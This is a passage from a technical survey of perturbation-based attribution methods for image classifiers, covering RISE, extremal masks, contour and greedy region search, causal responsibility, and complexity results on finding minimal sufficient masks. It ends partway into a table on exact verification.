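A wider patch helps only if the interchangeable pixels are neighbours. If the three pixels lie in a row and the patch covers two of them, both patch positions lower the score by 1, so every pixel gets the value 1. The map now includes pixels 1 and 2, but it no longer shows that only pixel 3 has no substitute.

Photographs contain the same kind of redundancy. Chockler and colleagues show a picture of a starfish in which four separate regions are each enough for the label "starfish", so a patch that hides one leaves three others.

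Occlusion is now mostly of historical interest. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not include it in its comparison of attribution methods, where the oldest method based on hiding parts of the image is RISE.

### Averaging over random masks

RISE, the 2018 method of Petsiuk and colleagues, estimates a pixel's average score over the random masks that keep it. In its simplest form it draws N masks, each of which keeps any given pixel with probability q, and gives pixel i the value

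a_i = [M_1(i)·f(x_1) + … + M_N(i)·f(x_N)] / (qN)

Here M_k(i) is 1 if mask k keeps pixel i and 0 otherwise, and x_k is the image after applying mask k. The method requires N classifier runs and no gradients.

Sarpong and Commey group occlusion, RISE and LIME together because each method's choice of perturbations defines which images count as neighbours of the original. The three-pixel example shows how much this choice matters. When each pixel was equally likely to be kept or hidden, the RISE map was 0 for pixels 1 and 2 and 0.25 for pixel 3. A fourth pixel with no effect would get −0.25, so pixels 1 and 2 now stand out from the irrelevant one. This is because half of the masks hide pixel 2, and in those masks keeping pixel 1 raises the score by 1.

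The drawback is sampling noise, and halving it takes four times as many runs. The number of runs varies widely between published tests. Chen and colleagues gave RISE 500 runs per image, while Gu and colleagues gave it 5,000. Chen and colleagues also object that averaging can hide the effect of regions that matter only in combination. If the classifier responds only when five regions are all visible, and each is visible half the time, only one mask in 32 shows all five.

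### Optimising a blur mask

In 2017 Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi replaced random masks with a search for a single good one. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, write the objective as

maximise f(m⊗x) − λ‖m‖₁ − β·R(m)

Here m is a continuous mask, and m⊗x is the image x, blurred more strongly where the mask value is lower. As in the distortion programs, λ is the penalty per pixel. R(m) penalises ragged shapes. Without it, the search tends to find odd patterns that fool the network, much as adversarial examples do, and reveal little about how the network normally behaves.

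Each gradient step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The method therefore needs access to gradients, but it can adjust all the pixels in every step.

This search does detect interchangeable pixels. Blur has no effect on the all-white example, so here hidden pixels fade to black instead, and there is no penalty for ragged shapes. For any λ between 0 and 1, the best mask has m3 = 1 and m1 + m2 = 1, so it keeps pixel 3 and one pixel's worth of the other two, in any proportion.

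The example also shows why people found the method hard to use. At λ = 0.9 the best mask keeps two pixels' worth of the image, and at λ = 1.1 it hides everything. For a photograph, nobody knows in advance which values of λ will cause such jumps. Fong and colleagues add that the score, the area and the raggedness have no common unit, so masks found with different weights are hard to compare.

### Fixing the area

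Their remedy in 2019 was to fix the area and optimise only the score:

m_a = the smooth mask of area a that maximises f(m⊗x)

Repeating the search for several areas gives a curve of the best score found at each area. The extremal perturbation is the smallest mask whose score reaches a chosen level, such as the score of the untouched image. For a photograph of a porcupine, a mask covering about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image. Blurring the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything.

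To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a list of zeros followed by the desired number of ones. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. If the three-pixel mask should keep two pixels, the target list is (0, 1, 1). The mask (0.5, 0.5, 1) has the right total but differs from the target by 0.5 in two places, so its penalty is 0.5. The mask (1, 0, 1) sorts to exactly the target and has no penalty. Both masks have a score of 0.5, so the penalty makes the binary one the better solution. The distortion programs described earlier don't favour binary masks, and (0.5, 0.5, 1) was a good solution to them.

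Fong and colleagues ran 1,600 gradient steps for each of six areas between 5% and 80%, or 9,600 forward and backward passes per image. They reason that an extremal mask describes a whole family of masks, since no smaller one reaches the same score. This would follow if each search found the true optimum, but gradient steps don't guarantee that, and the six areas are far apart.

The paper also describes a deletion version, which looks for the region whose removal lowers the score most. On the three-pixel image with an area of one pixel, this version selects pixel 3 and has the same blind spot as occlusion. A hybrid version subtracts the score of the image without the region from the score of the region alone. With an area of two pixels, it selects pixel 3 together with pixel 1 or pixel 2.

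### Drawing an outline

A mask with a free value at every pixel can break up into scattered fragments, and smoothing it costs detail. Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, optimise a closed curve instead. They place a centre point in the image and describe the distance from the centre to the edge in each direction θ by

r(θ) = r0 + Re(w_1·e^(iθ) + … + w_K·e^(iKθ))

where Re takes the real part, which the method rescales to stay positive. The K complex coefficients, the radius r0 and the two coordinates of the centre make 2K + 3 numbers in all. With K = 10 that is 23 numbers, against 50,176 pixels in an image of 224 by 224.

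The search looks for a curve such that blurring the image outside it changes the network's internal description of the image little, while blurring the image inside it changes that description a lot. Two further terms in the objective favour small areas and penalise wavy edges.

Karimzadeh and colleagues tested the outlines on 100 ImageNet photographs and 100 from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They measured the share of each map that lay within the area people had marked as the object. The older method in the table is the smooth mask of Fong and colleagues.

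| Network and images | Outline | Smooth mask of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.779 | 0.806 |
| ResNet-50, COCO | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| DINO, ImageNet | 0.814 | 0.758 |
| DINO, COCO | 0.652 | 0.538 |

The outline does better in three cases out of four, but the measure is agreement with people, and a classifier may depend on something else, as the clownfish example shows. Karimzadeh and colleagues also measured faithfulness on the ImageNet photographs, by testing how well a region's importance predicted the drop in the score when that region was removed. For ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.050 with outlines and 0.091 with smooth masks. For DINO, a transformer trained without labels, it was 0.045 with outlines and −0.052 with smooth masks. All four values are close to zero, so this test gives little evidence that either method is faithful.

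The shape also limits which masks are possible. If the three pixels lie in a row, one outline can enclose pixels 2 and 3, but it cannot enclose pixels 1 and 3 without pixel 2. Several outlines can cover separate objects. The method favours rounded shapes, so long, thin objects remain a problem.

### Networks trained to output masks

Optimising a mask for each image is slow when there are thousands of images. Piotr Dabkowski and Yarin Gal therefore trained a second network to predict the mask directly. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, in *What You See is What You Classify* (2022), extended the idea with a network that produces a separate mask for every class in one forward pass.

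During training, the classifier stays fixed and the mask network learns to minimise

L = L_class + λ_e·L_rest + λ_a·L_area + λ_s·L_smooth

L_class is low when the classifier predicts the correct labels from the masked image alone. L_rest is low when the classifier's prediction from the rest of the image is as uncertain as possible across the classes. The other two terms keep the masks small and smooth. Training requires only the images and labels used to train the classifier, not hand-drawn outlines.

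Once trained, the mask network is orders of magnitude faster than a separate search for each image. But every new classifier needs a new mask network, and training it requires gradients through the classifier. Stalder and colleagues also train on the true labels rather than the classifier's decisions. They justify this by assuming that the classifier is very accurate on its training images, so the method is less suitable for a classifier that makes many errors.

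A mask of pixel 3 alone would score badly on L_class, because the classifier does not output "yes" when given only that pixel. Training therefore discourages the mistake that occlusion leads to. The mask for any one image is still only a prediction, but running the classifier once on the masked image shows whether it is correct.

### Responsibility

Chockler and colleagues start from a definition of causation instead of a score to maximise. Their tool, ReX, gives each pixel a degree of responsibility, an idea from the theory of actual causality, which concerns whether one particular event caused another.

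Responsibility explicitly accounts for substitutes. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, call a pixel a cause if there is a set of other pixels, called a witness, such that hiding any part of the witness leaves the decision unchanged, but hiding the whole witness together with the pixel changes it. If the smallest witness has k pixels, the pixel's responsibility is 1/(k + 1).

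In the three-pixel image, hiding pixel 3 alone changes the decision, so its witness is empty and its responsibility is 1. Pixel 1 needs the witness {2} and pixel 2 needs the witness {1}, so each has responsibility 1/2. An irrelevant pixel has no witness and gets 0. The 2026 version instead defines responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains the pixel. All three pixels then get 1/2, because the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Both definitions give the interchangeable pixels 1 and 2 nonzero responsibility, but only the older one gives a higher value to pixel 3, which has no substitute. ReX's procedure, as both versions describe it, follows the older formula.

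Exact responsibility would require trying every set of pixels, so ReX starts with large blocks and refines them. It splits the image at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier on every combination of hidden and visible rectangles. It then takes the rectangles that were enough to preserve the label, splits each into four, and repeats the process until a piece has fewer than ten pixels or all four pieces have the same responsibility. If two rectangles are needed together, ReX keeps one visible while it refines the other.

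A single unlucky split can distort the result, so ReX averages over 20 random starting splits. Finally, it adds pixels to an empty mask in order of responsibility until the classifier returns the original label.

In the worst case, the number of classifier runs is proportional to the number of pixels. By default, ReX saves work by refining only the smallest combination that preserves the label. On one graphics card, it took about six seconds per image, including extracting the mask, while RISE took about ten seconds just to produce its map.

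In their tests, Chockler and colleagues applied the same extraction step to other tools' maps. The table shows the average share of an ImageNet photograph needed to preserve the label when using each map.

| Tool | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 6.2% | 33.6% |
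| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 43.6% | 54.8% |

The extraction stops only when the classifier gives the original label, so every mask passes the same test of baseline sufficiency. This makes the comparison fair in one important respect, since any difference in size consists of pixels that a better map would have left out. The comparison does not show that ReX's masks are minimal, because the extraction never tries to remove a pixel it has added.

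The paper's overall figure of 3% to 5% of the image fits the two convolutional networks but not the transformer, whose averages on four sets of photographs ranged from 14% to 22%. LIME also had higher insertion scores than ReX on the transformer (0.73 against 0.69 on ImageNet).

### Adding regions greedily

The newest methods build the mask directly, one region at a time. They divide the image into about 50 regions of similar colour and texture, called superpixels, and start with all of them hidden. At every step they try revealing each hidden region and keep the one that improves an objective most. The order in which they reveal the regions is the attribution map.

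Everything depends on the objective. Gu and colleagues write the usual one as

F(S) = f(S) + f(U) − f(U∖S)

where f(S) is the score with only the regions in S visible. The first term rewards a set that is enough for the decision, and the last rewards a set whose removal destroys it. The middle term is the score of the whole image, a constant.

For the first step on the three-pixel image, with black replacement, the values are:

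| Pixel added | Score with only it visible | Score with only it hidden | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A search that rewarded only keeping pixels would score all three equally, so it might start with pixel 1 and produce the order 1, 3, 2, which has the worse deletion score in the earlier comparison. A search that rewarded only removing pixels would find pixel 3 but score pixels 1 and 2 the same as an irrelevant pixel. The combined objective is −1.5 for the empty set. In this example, pixel 3 always adds 2, pixels 1 and 2 always add 1 each, and an irrelevant pixel adds nothing. The search therefore takes pixel 3 first and then pixel 1 or 2, and the two chosen pixels form a minimal sufficient set.

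Chen and colleagues' method, LiMA, uses a richer objective with four parts. Two reward keeping and removal, but they compare the network's internal features with those of the target class instead of using the score. The third rewards confident predictions, and the fourth rewards regions that differ from those already chosen. Chen and colleagues chose the weights by experiment. They are 20, 5, 0.05 and 0.01, so the first two parts count most. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented an earlier version in a paper also titled *Less is More*. That version came with a guarantee for the greedy search that the 2025 paper no longer assumes.

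Plain greedy search evaluates n candidates in the first step, n − 1 in the second and so on, for a total of n(n + 1)/2 evaluations of the objective, or 1,225 for 49 regions. LiMA fills the order from both ends. In each round it puts the best region at the front, then takes the eight least promising candidates and puts the weakest of them at the back. This cuts the evaluations to 805. Each evaluation needs about two runs of the network, one for the visible regions and one for the rest, so the total is at most 1,660 runs instead of 2,500. The number of runs still grows quadratically, so doubling the number of regions roughly quadruples it.

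Chen and colleagues compared LiMA with other methods on three large models that link images to text, using 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each model. RISE was among the stronger of the other methods.

| Model | Insertion, LiMA | Insertion, RISE | Deletion, LiMA | Deletion, RISE | Seconds, LiMA | Seconds, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 0.744 | 0.535 | 0.093 | 0.162 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
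| ImageBind | 0.746 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.153 | 39.5 | 11.2 |
| LanguageBind | 0.606 | 0.475 | 0.064 | 0.115 | 199.4 | 67.5 |

LiMA beats RISE on both scores for every model, but takes three to four times as long. RISE had only 500 runs in this test, less than a third as many as LiMA, but greedy search also clearly beat RISE when Gu and colleagues gave RISE 5,000 runs. Part of greedy search's advantage comes from the test itself, because greedy search optimises almost the same quantity that insertion and deletion scores measure.

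### From every candidate to a shortlist

Greedy search wastes most of its runs on regions that have no chance of coming next. PhaseWin, by Gu and colleagues, keeps the objective F and proceeds in phases:

1. Compute the gain in F from adding each remaining region, and accept the region with the largest gain.
2. Compare the other gains with that one. Put regions above a certain fraction of it on a shortlist, drop those below a very small fraction, and leave the rest for the next phase.
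3. Place the top 16 regions of the shortlist in a window. Recompute the gains of only the most promising ones, accept or postpone them, and refill the window from the shortlist.
4. End the phase when a recomputed gain falls too far below that of the last accepted region.

The saving comes from step 3, where the method accepts several regions without scoring all the others again.

Gu and colleagues prove that the number of evaluations grows only linearly with the number of regions, n, if the image's regions fall into groups where the first region from a group brings a large gain and later ones bring little. Each full phase then adds a region from at least one new group, so with q groups there are at most q full phases. Each phase scans at most n regions once, in addition to the work in the window. If q and the window stay fixed as n grows, the total number of evaluations is proportional to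 n.

Interchangeable pixels may not form such a group. In the three-pixel example, {1, 2} is not a group because the objective also rewards removing both pixels, so pixel 2 adds 1 to F even after pixel 1 is in the set. Each pixel is then its own group, q equals n, and the bound becomes quadratic again.

The main classification test used 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, each divided into 50 regions. These results are for CLIP ViT-L/14. The protocol differs from that of Chen and colleagues, so the scores are not comparable with those in the LiMA table.

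| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Classifier runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 1,736 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 872 |
| HSIC-Attribution | 0.676 | 0.262 | 1,536 |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 5,000 |

PhaseWin needs half as many runs as full greedy search, and its insertion score is 3% lower. The loss is larger on harder questions, such as which regions of a misclassified photograph support the correct class. On the same model, PhaseWin's insertion score for the correct class was 0.429, against 0.483 for full greedy search. RISE, which uses random masks, scored 0.199, so for diagnosing errors, the choice between search and random masks matters far more than the choice between the two searches.

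PhaseWin also works on models that generate text. Gu and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-VL, an open 2025 model that describes images, to look for the image regions behind selected words of a caption. On the seven-billion-parameter version, PhaseWin had an insertion score of 0.616 after 1,402 runs, compared with 0.628 after 2,932 runs for full greedy search and 0.554 after 5,000 runs for RISE.

In Gu and colleagues' object detection experiments, PhaseWin needed fewer runs than full greedy search, by a factor of three to five and a half at the sizes tested. They say that their experiments also confirm that the number of runs grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of regions, but the detection results don't show this. On COCO photographs, going from 50 to 100 regions raised the number of runs from 2,549 to 10,100 for full greedy search, about four times as many, and from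 537 to 2,853 for PhaseWin, more than five times as many. This comparison doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes a fixed window, because the larger setting also used a window twice as wide and a stricter stopping rule.

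## Whether hardness results rule out exact or near-exact masks

Macdonald and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient mask is hard to find, even approximately, and conclude that this justifies heuristic methods. The theorems don't fully support that conclusion, because they cover only the smallest mask and worst-case classifiers. The problem is easier if a minimal mask is enough or the classifier has a convenient structure.

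### The complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how the work of answering them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. NP contains those where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Checking a proposed assignment is easy, but no known algorithm quickly finds one for every satisfiable formula. The class coNP contains the questions where every "no" has such a proof.

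A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would prove that P = NP, which few researchers believe.

Masks also involve two larger classes:

- NP^PP builds on PP, the class of majority questions, such as whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true. An NP^PP problem asks whether something exists that passes such a majority test.
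- Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there an A such that every B has a certain property?"

The search for a small mask always involves deciding whether one exists that meets a condition, and that condition depends on the kind of sufficiency. The table gives the hardness results for ReLU networks, where d is the number of pixels and α is any fixed positive number.

| Sufficiency | Checking one mask | Is there a sufficient mask of at most k pixels? | Approximation factor that is hard to achieve |
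|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | one run of the classifier | NP-complete | d^(1−α) |
| probabilistic | PP-hard | NP^PP-hard | d^(1−α) |
| robust | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | d^(1/2−α) |

### What the theorems assume

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* that deciding whether a probabilistically sufficient mask of at most k pixels exists is NP^PP-complete. They assume that every pixel is 0 or 1, that the classifier is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, and that hidden pixels are independent fair coin flips. The required probability δ is at least 1/2 and less than 1.

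Wäldchen and colleagues start their proof from the problem of deciding whether the first k variables of a formula can be set so that most settings of the others make it true, which is known to be complete for NP^PP. A mask can only keep the value that a pixel already has, so they represent each of the k variables by two pixels, one black and one white. Whenever the two disagree, an extra random pixel determines the output with even odds, so only fillings in which they agree can change which output is in the majority. Keeping the black pixel then amounts to setting the variable to 0, and keeping the white one to setting it to 1. Further additions to the circuit raise the threshold from one half to δ and ensure that keeping any other pixels does not help.

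A ReLU network can simulate any such circuit. On inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes NOT, and ReLU(x1 + … + xn − (n − 1)) computes AND. Hardness results for circuits therefore also apply to ReLU networks.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that finding a minimum robustly sufficient mask is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks with black and white pixels, when hidden pixels may take either value. The result holds even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers.

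In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) extend the result to continuous pixel values. To prevent grey values from creating counterexamples that do not exist in black and white, they add units that compute |p − 1/2| − 1/2 for each pixel p, which is zero only when p is 0 or 1. If any pixel has another value, the network returns the original class. Their construction uses a perturbation radius above 1, but a small radius is no easier in the worst case, because a network's first layer can magnify a small range into a large one.

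### Why approximation does not help

In practice, a mask twice as large as the minimum might be good enough. An algorithm approximates the minimum within a factor c if its masks are never more than c times the minimum size. Keeping the whole image achieves a factor of d, unless the empty mask is sufficient. Macdonald and colleagues show that, for probabilistic sufficiency, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) unless P = NP. With α = 0.1 and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that factor would be about 17,000. The theorem is asymptotic, so it doesn't rule out a better result at this particular size.

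The proof pads a SAT formula with a long conjunction. It is shortest when black replaces the hidden pixels:

1. Take any formula φ with n variables, and an all-white image with n + M pixels. Call the first n pixels u and the other M pixels v.
2. Let the classifier say "yes" if φ is true of the u pixels, with white meaning true, or if all the v pixels are white. The all-white image is then a "yes" whatever φ is.
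3. A mask now chooses an assignment for φ, because the u pixels it keeps are true and those it hides are false. If φ can be satisfied, keeping its true variables preserves the "yes", so at most n pixels are enough. If φ cannot be satisfied, a sufficient mask has to keep all M of the v pixels.
4. Let M be (2n)^(1/α), rounded up. If φ can be satisfied, an algorithm with a factor of d^(1−α) returns fewer than M pixels. Otherwise it returns at least M. The size of the mask therefore reveals whether φ can be satisfied, and the algorithm solves SAT.

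For example, with n = 10 and α = 1/2, M is 400 and the image has 410 pixels. The algorithm's factor is the square root of 410, or about 20.2. The algorithm returns at most 202 pixels if the formula can be satisfied and at least 400 if it cannot.

With random replacement, a hidden u pixel may turn white, so hiding it no longer sets its variable to false. Macdonald and colleagues give each variable several pixels and count it as true only if all of them are white. A variable with seven hidden pixels is accidentally true with probability 1/128. For ten variables and δ = 0.9, seven pixels each are enough, because the chance that any variable is accidentally true is at most 10/128, about 8%. The conjunction also needs one or more extra pixels, so that a mask of M pixels cannot cover all of it. The rest of the argument is the same, with 70 pixels in place of 10.

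For robust sufficiency, Bassan, Eliav and Gur obtain the smaller factor d^(1/2−α), but show that beating it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard rather than NP-hard. The square root comes from their reduction, which starts from a problem about logical formulas with n variables that is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to approximate within n^(1−α). The reduction copies the variables, producing a network with up to n² inputs, so a factor of n is only the square root of the number of inputs. A different reduction might give a stronger result.

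Their paper also states the factor d^(1−α) for baseline sufficiency. The padding proof above establishes this factor, but the proof they give for it does not work. They translate the problem of finding the largest clique in a graph, a set of points all connected to each other, into a classifier with one pixel per point. A mask is sufficient for this classifier if it keeps at least one pixel from every unconnected pair, so the smallest mask is everything outside the largest clique. But a good approximation of the smallest mask need not give a good approximation of the largest clique. A mask at most twice the minimum size can be found by repeatedly adding both pixels of any unconnected pair that has neither in the mask, until every such pair is covered. The pairs added this way don't overlap, and any sufficient mask needs at least one pixel from each.

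### What the theorems leave open

A minimal mask is far easier to find than a minimum one. For robust sufficiency, the deletion algorithm finds a minimal mask with one verifier call per pixel. Each call may take exponential time in the worst case, since checking a mask is coNP-complete, but the algorithm avoids searching among exponentially many masks. With black replacement, one pass over the pixels may not be enough, because dropping one pixel can make another removable. However, d(d + 1)/2 runs of the classifier are always enough to reach a mask from which no single pixel can be dropped.

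The disadvantage is that a minimal mask can be much larger than the minimum. Consider an all-white image with a pixel u and M further pixels v1 to vM, and let the score be

u + ReLU(v1 + … + vM − (M − 1)) − 0.5

The decision is "yes" if u stays white or if all the v pixels do. If the deletion algorithm tests u first, it drops u and then keeps all M other pixels. If it tests u last, it returns u alone. Both masks are minimal. Ranking the pixels by their individual effects does not help, because turning any one pixel black lowers the score by exactly 1.

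The probability check is also easier than its PP-hardness suggests. It is PP-hard because the true probability may be so close to δ that a single filling decides the answer, but users rarely care about such cases. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore only require the check to separate masks with a probability of at least δ from those below δ − γ, for a chosen gap γ. They prove that 2·ln(3)/γ² random fillings, rounded up, give the right answer at least two times in three. For γ = 0.1, that is 220 runs of the classifier, regardless of the number of pixels, and about 920 runs raise the reliability to 99%.

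Searching for the smallest mask is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, even with the gap, approximating its size to within a factor of d^(1−α) is NP-hard.

An exact search may still be small enough to complete. The theorems are about how the search grows with the number of pixels, but many masks are made of regions. With 20 regions there are 1,048,576 masks, and if hidden regions are replaced with black, one can find the minimum by trying them all. With 50 regions, about 2.4 million masks have five regions or fewer, so trying all of those would either find the minimum or prove that it has more than five regions. Heuristics need far fewer classifier runs, but an exact search of this size is realistic for a single important image.

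The theorems' implications for trained networks are less clear. The networks in the proofs contain logical formulas chosen to be difficult, and there is no obvious reason why a network trained on photographs would contain one. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that their analysis covers only the worst case, and that people regularly solve optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general. However, no theorem shows that masks are easy to compute for trained networks. Training can matter, as it did for the tightness of linear bounds in experiments by Salman and colleagues.

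Bassan, Eliav and Gur train the classifier to output its own mask along with its decision. Two extra terms in the training objective reward masks that preserve the decision and masks that are small. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, their robust version produced masks that covered 13% of the image on average, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points. An attack on the hidden pixels failed to change the decision in 90% of cases, but a failed attack does not prove that no change to those pixels would alter the decision. The method also does not help with classifiers that are already trained.

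### Classifiers with easier masks

The hardness results do not apply to some types of classifier. The table shows what Barceló and colleagues found for classifiers with two classes and pixels that are 0 or 1. The counting problems in the last row are #P-complete, which makes them at least as hard as NP-complete problems.

| Task | Linear classifier | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
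| Find the fewest pixels whose change alters the decision | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Check a mask for robust sufficiency | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find a minimum robustly sufficient mask | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the fillings that give a "yes" | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |

The first row is the search for a smallest necessary set. For networks, this is easier than the search for a smallest sufficient set, because a single altered image is enough to prove that a set of pixels can change the decision. For a decision tree, checking a given mask is easy but finding the smallest one is not, which is surprising because people often regard trees as the most readable models.

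For a linear classifier with two classes, sorting the pixels by how much each can lower the score is enough to find a minimum mask, as in FAME's two-class case. Suppose four white pixels give the score 3·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 + x4 − 3.5, which is 3.5 when all are 1. Letting the pixels vary between 0 and 1 can lower the score by 3, 2, 1 and 1 respectively. Freeing pixels 3 and 4 lowers it by at most 2, so it stays positive and the answer is still "yes". Freeing pixel 2 as well could lower it by 4 and make it negative, so the minimum mask is {1, 2}. With more than two classes, the task becomes the harder knapsack problem that arises in FAME.

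Monotone classifiers, whose score never falls when a pixel gets brighter, make the check easy but not the search. To test a mask for a "yes" decision, one sets every hidden pixel to its darkest permitted value and runs the classifier once. The deletion algorithm then finds a minimal mask in d runs, without a verifier. The three-pixel example used throughout is monotone, and a small extension of it shows why the minimum remains hard. Choose a list of pixel pairs (i, j) and let the score be

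0.5 − the sum of ReLU(1 − xi − xj) over all the listed pairs

The network's score is 0.5 on an all-white image and falls to −0.5 or lower if both pixels of a listed pair turn black. A robustly sufficient mask must therefore keep at least one pixel from each pair, and finding the smallest such mask is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. The network is monotone and has only one hidden layer.

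The minimum for the pair network is easy to approximate, however. Keeping both pixels of each uncovered pair gives a mask at most twice the minimum size. Greedy search, which always keeps the pixel that covers the most uncovered pairs, gives a mask at most about 1 + ln(D) times the minimum, where D is the largest number of pairs that share one pixel. This bound holds because a pixel covers fewer new pairs the more pixels the mask already contains. This property, diminishing returns, is called submodularity. When the score is monotone and submodular, greedy search comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimum, which is far better than d^(1−α).

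Neural additive models extend the sorting method to a more flexible type of network. Such a model passes each input through its own small network and adds up the results:

score(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + … + f_d(x_d)

In their 2026 paper on these models, Bassan and colleagues use a verifier to bound how far each small network can lower the score, narrowing the bounds until the inputs can be sorted by this amount. A binary search then finds how many inputs from the top of the list must be kept, which gives a proven minimum. The number of verifier calls this search makes on the full model grows with the logarithm of d, so 784 inputs would take about ten calls instead of 784. The preparatory calls on the small networks are additional, but they can run in parallel.

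Experiments on three tables of medical and credit data show how much smaller a minimum set can be than a minimal one. The deletion algorithm ran once in column order and once in an order based on each input's effect on the score.

| Data | Inputs in the minimum set | Minimal set, column order | Minimal set, order by effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 16.6 | 16.3 |
| Credit | 3.8 | 12.4 | 3.8 |
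| FICO home-equity credit | 5.6 | 15.6 | 9.5 |

A good order almost closed the gap on the credit data but barely narrowed it on the breast cancer data. The method is of little use for images, because a sum of separate effects cannot represent how pixels combine. Even the three-pixel example is not additive, since pixels 1 and 2 can replace each other.

### Greedy search and the 1 − 1/e guarantee

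Greedy search over image regions would be easier to trust with a guarantee like the one for the pair network. A classical theorem gives such a guarantee for the slightly different task of choosing a fixed number k of regions to maximise an objective F. If F is submodular, never falls when a region is added, and is zero for the empty set, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. At each step, adding some region from the best set would close at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best value, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e.

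Papers on greedy attribution have often appealed to this theorem, but Gu and colleagues show that it does not apply to the objective that these methods use. Written with G for the score and U for the set of all regions, that objective is

F(X) = G(X) + G(U) − G(U∖X)

The same formula for the complement is F(U∖X) = G(U∖X) + G(U) − G(X). When the two are added, everything cancels except 2·G(U), so F(X) + F(U∖X) is the same for every X.

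Given this constant sum, F can have diminishing returns (that is, be submodular) only if it is additive. Adding a region e to X changes F by exactly as much as adding e to the set of all other regions outside X, so a region adds as much when it comes first as when it comes last. If F is submodular, a region's gain can never increase as more regions are added before it, so equal first and last gains mean that the gain stays constant. Each region then adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, which makes F additive. The guarantee is unnecessary in that case, because picking the k regions that add the most is already optimal.

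The three-pixel example happens to be such a case, but the following one is more typical. Suppose an image has three white spots, and G is 1 if at least one is visible and 0 otherwise. As the spots appear one by one, F goes from 0 to 1, stays at 1, and then rises to 2. The gains are 1, 0 and 1, so returns diminish and then recover. If the classifier instead needs all three spots, F takes the same values, even though a single spot is sufficient for the first classifier and useless for the second.

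Gu and colleagues replace the classical guarantee with a weaker one for PhaseWin. It rests on the same grouping of regions as their bound on the number of evaluations. The large gains from new groups must have diminishing returns, and apart from these gains a region may add no more than a small amount r. They also assume that PhaseWin never discards all the regions of a group before it has used one of them. If S is the set of the first k regions that PhaseWin picks and S* is the best set of at most k regions, then

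F(S) ≥ C·(F(S*) − k·r)

The constant C depends on how close each accepted region comes to the best one available, and on how readily the method discards regions. It approaches 1 − 1/e if PhaseWin nearly always takes the best region and discards almost none. If the method accepts ten regions that each bring at least 80% of the best available gain, and discards none, C is 0.57. A similar bound for the score G also requires that F stay between two linear functions of G. Gu and colleagues give a counterexample in which the method fails without this assumption.

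The symmetry that ruled out submodularity also limits the grouping assumption. F gives a region the same gain whether it is added first or last. If a region shares its group with another, it brings the large gain when added first but at most r when added last, because the other region is already there. These gains are equal, so the "large" gain cannot exceed r. For this objective, each group with a truly large gain can therefore contain only one region. The quadratic bound for the three-pixel example is consistent with this result.

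A search that maximises G alone avoids this conflict, and the guarantee could apply to it if the classifier's score has the assumed structure. But the methods with the best insertion and deletion scores use F, so the case for using them depends on those scores.

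## How large a network exact methods can handle

The hardness theorems describe the worst case, so only measurements can show how long a proof takes on a trained network. Published figures are hard to compare because mask size and computing time both depend heavily on the perturbation radius. When Bassan and colleagues raised the radius from 0.007 to 0.012 for one digit classifier in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, the average mask grew from 59 to 219 pixels and the time per image rose from 53 to 110 seconds.

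### From 20 ReLUs to 230,000

The FaVeX tests by De Palma and colleagues cover the widest range of network sizes. They report that earlier work had reached proven minimal masks only on networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. Their two smallest networks have two hidden layers of 10 or 50 ReLUs each. The tests ran on one graphics card (an Nvidia RTX 6000 or 8000) with six processor cores and 20 GB of memory, and the verifier had a limit of 300 seconds per query. Each row shows averages over 100 test images, with times in seconds per image.

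| ReLUs | Images | Radius | Mask (share of image) | One pixel at a time | Halving | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
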